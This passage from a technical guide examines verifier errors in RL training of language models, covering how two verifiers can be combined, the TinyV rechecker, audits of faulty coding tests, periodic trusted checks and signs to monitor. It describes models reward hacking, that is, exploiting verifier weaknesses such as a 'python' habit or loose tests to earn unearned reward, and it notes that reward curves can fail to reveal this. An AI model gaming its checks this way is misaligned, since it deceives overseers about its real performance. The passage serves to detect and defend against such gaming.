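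| Shared false positives | 0.10, 0.28, 0.62 | 0.20, 0.02, 0.78 |
| Shared false negatives | 0.02, 0.20, 0.78 | 0.28, 0.10, 0.62 |
| Both types shared | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.70 |

The two values of J in each row add up to 1.40, the sum of the verifiers' separate values, whatever the correlation. This is because the number of outputs that both accept plus the number that at least one accepts equals A's acceptances plus B's. A change in correlation that improves one rule therefore makes the other worse. If the verifiers share false positives, requiring both to accept does little to prevent them and still adds false negatives.

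If errors are random, the model's accuracy should decide whether both verifiers must accept an output or only one. When 95% of outputs are wrong, the advantage gap between correct and wrong outputs in large GRPO groups is 3.07 if both must accept and 1.51 if one is enough. When 95% are correct, these values swap. Averaging the two verdicts instead keeps the gap in average reward at 0.70 with less noise. A prompt of medium difficulty then needs about 1.5 times as many outputs as with a perfect verifier, compared with 1.9 times under either of the other rules.

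If the model can exploit a weakness in one of two verifiers, the reward should require both to accept. Suppose one kind of wrong output always fools verifier A and fools verifier B 20% of the time. If both must accept, that output earns 0.2 on average, and an honest attempt earns more once the model is right more than 26% of the time. If one acceptance is enough, the wrong output always earns 1, while even a model that is always right earns only 0.98 on average.

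The rules also differ in how many outputs B must check. If both must accept, B needs to check only the outputs A accepted, and if either can accept, only those A rejected. On a hard prompt where A accepts 13.5% of outputs, B checks 13.5% under the first rule and 86.5% under the second.

J improves when both verifiers mostly make the same type of error, independently of each other. Two verifiers that each have ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2 reach J = 0.77 if acceptance by either is enough, but only 0.63 if both must accept. Rechecking rejections with a second verifier therefore suits strict rule-based checkers.

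### TinyV's training results

TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter judging model that rechecks only the answers a rule-based verifier has rejected, so a correct answer is rewarded if either verifier accepts it. Xu and colleagues trained it on 159,000 labelled examples. They also built a version that writes out its reasoning before judging, but it was too slow to use in training. Rechecking with the standard version added 6% overhead to training.

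In one analysis of GRPO training, the rule-based checker accepted no outputs for 50% of prompts early in training. Two larger judging models found that only 35% of prompts had no correct output. The checker's errors therefore removed the training signal from about 15% of prompts.

The team then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 problems with and without TinyV. The table gives accuracy in percent.

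| Model | Verifier | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rule-based checker | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With TinyV | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rule-based checker | 62.7 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | With TinyV | 69.1 | 80.8 | 53.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |

Most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark the team built from problems whose answers are hard to check. Without it, the average gain is 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for the mathematics model. TinyV did slightly worse in two of the eight comparisons, and the results have no error bars.

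The training problems also favoured TinyV, because the team chose ones on which the rule-based checker had rejected correct answers. This may explain why TinyV helped so little when Cai and colleagues used it for appeals. They trained on DeepScaleR, which Xu and colleagues describe as a set of problems with easily checked answers. A verifier for rejections is therefore worth adding only if the audit finds many false rejections on the actual training prompts.

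*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming exercises with judging models as verifiers, and found that even a judge that recognized most correct programs could give poor training rewards. This does not conflict with TinyV's results, because TinyV only supplements a rule-based checker, while these judges gave every verdict. The programming experiment does not separate the effects of false positives and false negatives.

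### Repairing tests and dropping tasks

Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model with GRPO on different versions of their programming tasks. Each version had 512 tasks, and each run lasted 80 steps with eight outputs per task. The table shows the percentage of held-out tasks solved on two benchmarks of real software problems, averaged over three seeds.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
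|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with added tests against false positives | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Scores were 2.4 and 2.7 points higher with the audited tasks than with the original ones. The standard deviations between runs range from 1.1 to 2.1 points, so the advantage is plausible but not certain.

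Replacing never-solved tasks did not produce a similar gain because those tasks were mostly harmless. Never-solved tasks with faulty tests made up 11.1% of GRPO groups but only 0.9% of the groups with mixed rewards, which are the only ones that update the model. Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved made up 19.5% of the groups with mixed rewards, and a pass-rate filter keeps them. To find these tasks, the trainer has to check the tests themselves.

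Repairing faulty tasks was harder than removing them. Zhang and colleagues tried to repair 588 tasks, mostly by adding the missing requirement to the issue, and 184 passed a second audit. The untrained model solved these 184 tasks an average of 2.1 more times out of eight after the repair. But only 42 of the 512 audited training tasks had a repaired issue, so the training result mainly supports removing and replacing faulty tasks.

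A simpler audit, in which one language model rates the tasks without running code, might be enough. These ratings matched the final verdict on 91% or 95% of tasks, depending on the model. Nobody has yet tested whether training on tasks chosen this way gives the same gain.

The evidence for strengthening tests against false positives is mixed. The added tests in this experiment covered 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives. They changed the held-out scores by −0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between runs. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong programs, so these scores can't show whether the model wrote fewer such programs.

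Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, found a larger benefit. They had a language-model agent write plausible wrong fixes for 17,861 tasks, and 5,351 test suites accepted one. They strengthened 4,909 of these suites, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4,889 of the tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. The model trained on the stronger tests solved 59.1% of held-out problems after 200 steps, while the other never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps.

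The results probably differ because every task in Liu and colleagues' comparison had tests known to be too loose, compared with about a quarter in the other study. Liu and colleagues' result is also less certain because most of their comparisons used a single seed. Adding tests to a suite that is already strict is unlikely to be worth the effort, and the number of tests matters less than their variety. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) found that the roughly 100 tests per problem in an existing set were too similar, and reported fewer false positives with about 200 more diverse ones.

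### Occasional trusted checks

An accurate verifier is sometimes impractical to run on every output. Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional use is enough by alternating a faulty checker with an exact one in their arithmetic task. Using the exact checker on every tenth step mostly fixed the runs that had levelled off below clean accuracy. The run that collapsed under the "python" rule still collapsed at that frequency, only slightly more slowly, and needed the exact checker on every second step. With 256 outputs per step over 500 steps, using the exact checker on every tenth step requires 12,800 exact checks, and using it on every second step requires 64,000.

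In most cases the model kept its bad habit and combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted every output, so training steps that used it no longer changed the model, which learned only from steps that used the exact checker. When the habit conflicts with correct work, the faulty steps undo what the model learns from the exact ones, which may be why addressing collapse takes much more frequent exact checks.

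Spreading the checks randomly over outputs may work better than checking every output on some steps and none on others. The models did not exploit "python" when the verifier accepted it only half of the time, and checking a random half of all outputs exactly would also let through only half of the wrong answers with that word. The team did not compare the two schedules directly.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, construct a reward correction from partial audits. It makes accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely, provided that it outweighs the verifier's push towards the errors. A simple correction of this kind checks a random share q of outputs and gives each checked output the reward

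verdict + (trusted verdict − verdict) / q

The other outputs keep the verifier's verdict. With q = 0.1, a wrong output that the verifier accepts earns 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1, so its average reward is 0. This works for any pattern of verifier errors, including ones the trainer has not noticed. However, it makes rewards noisier. The reward in this example has a variance of 9. The method also needs a fixed reward scale, because group standardization would distort the average.

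### Signs to monitor during training

Moya and colleagues show that the signals available during this kind of training, such as reward curves, are in general insufficient to detect errors that the verifier accepts. The trainer therefore needs to regularly get trusted verdicts on a small random sample of fresh outputs. A sample of 200 has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points when half of the outputs are correct, so it can reveal a serious problem but not a small one.

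*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures how far each of seven deliberately degraded verifiers is from the truth before training, then uses an exact verifier to score every output while a 4-billion-parameter model trains on the degraded ones. Most trainers can't get an exact score for every output, but they can do the same with a sample.

**Observed reward rises but audited accuracy does not.** The average observed reward should equal ρ0 + J × accuracy, with ρ0 and J taken from the initial audit. If ρ0 = 0.1 and J = 0.7, a rise in the observed reward from 0.3 to 0.6 should mean that accuracy rose from 29% to 71%. If a new audit finds 40% instead, the verifier's error rates have changed.

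If the verifier rejects 20% of correct outputs (ρ1 = 0.2), it should accept only 80% of outputs even from a model that is always right. If acceptance rises above 80% and approaches 100%, the model has either learned to avoid false rejections, which is harmless, or found a way to trigger false acceptances. An audit of accepted outputs can show which.

The trainer can compare how often short word sequences, answer formats and lengths appear in the model's outputs with how often they appeared before training. If one becomes much more common, the trainer can then check whether the verifier accepts wrong outputs with that feature more often than other wrong outputs.

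Because the verifier's error rates drift, Cai and colleagues continuously estimate ρ1, the share of correct outputs it rejects, by sending a random sample of rejections to a judging model. Suppose the verifier accepts 400 of 1,000 outputs, and the judge overturns 6 of 60 sampled rejections. About 60 of the 600 rejections would then be false, so ρ1 would be about 60/460, or 13%. The estimate depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge also accepted 10% of the wrong answers it saw, the estimate for the same verifier would be 22%. The method also assumes that every accepted output is correct, so it can't detect a rise in false positives.

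A lower training reward does not necessarily mean a worse model. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the added tests reduced the reward by about 13 points on the tasks they covered, with no detectable change in held-out scores. Rewards from different verifiers are not comparable, so the trainer should compare the trained models on held-out problems with a separate, trusted checker.

Dropping prompts can also hide a decline in the model's performance. Liu and colleagues stopped training on tasks that the model had solved in all eight attempts and counted them as solved. Between steps 250 and 450, their 4-billion-parameter model's held-out score fell by 13.4% of its value, while the adjusted training reward fell by only 3.4%. When they retested the dropped tasks, the average reward fell from about 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500. A 9-billion-parameter model showed almost no such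 loss. A trainer who drops solved prompts should therefore retest a sample of them periodically.
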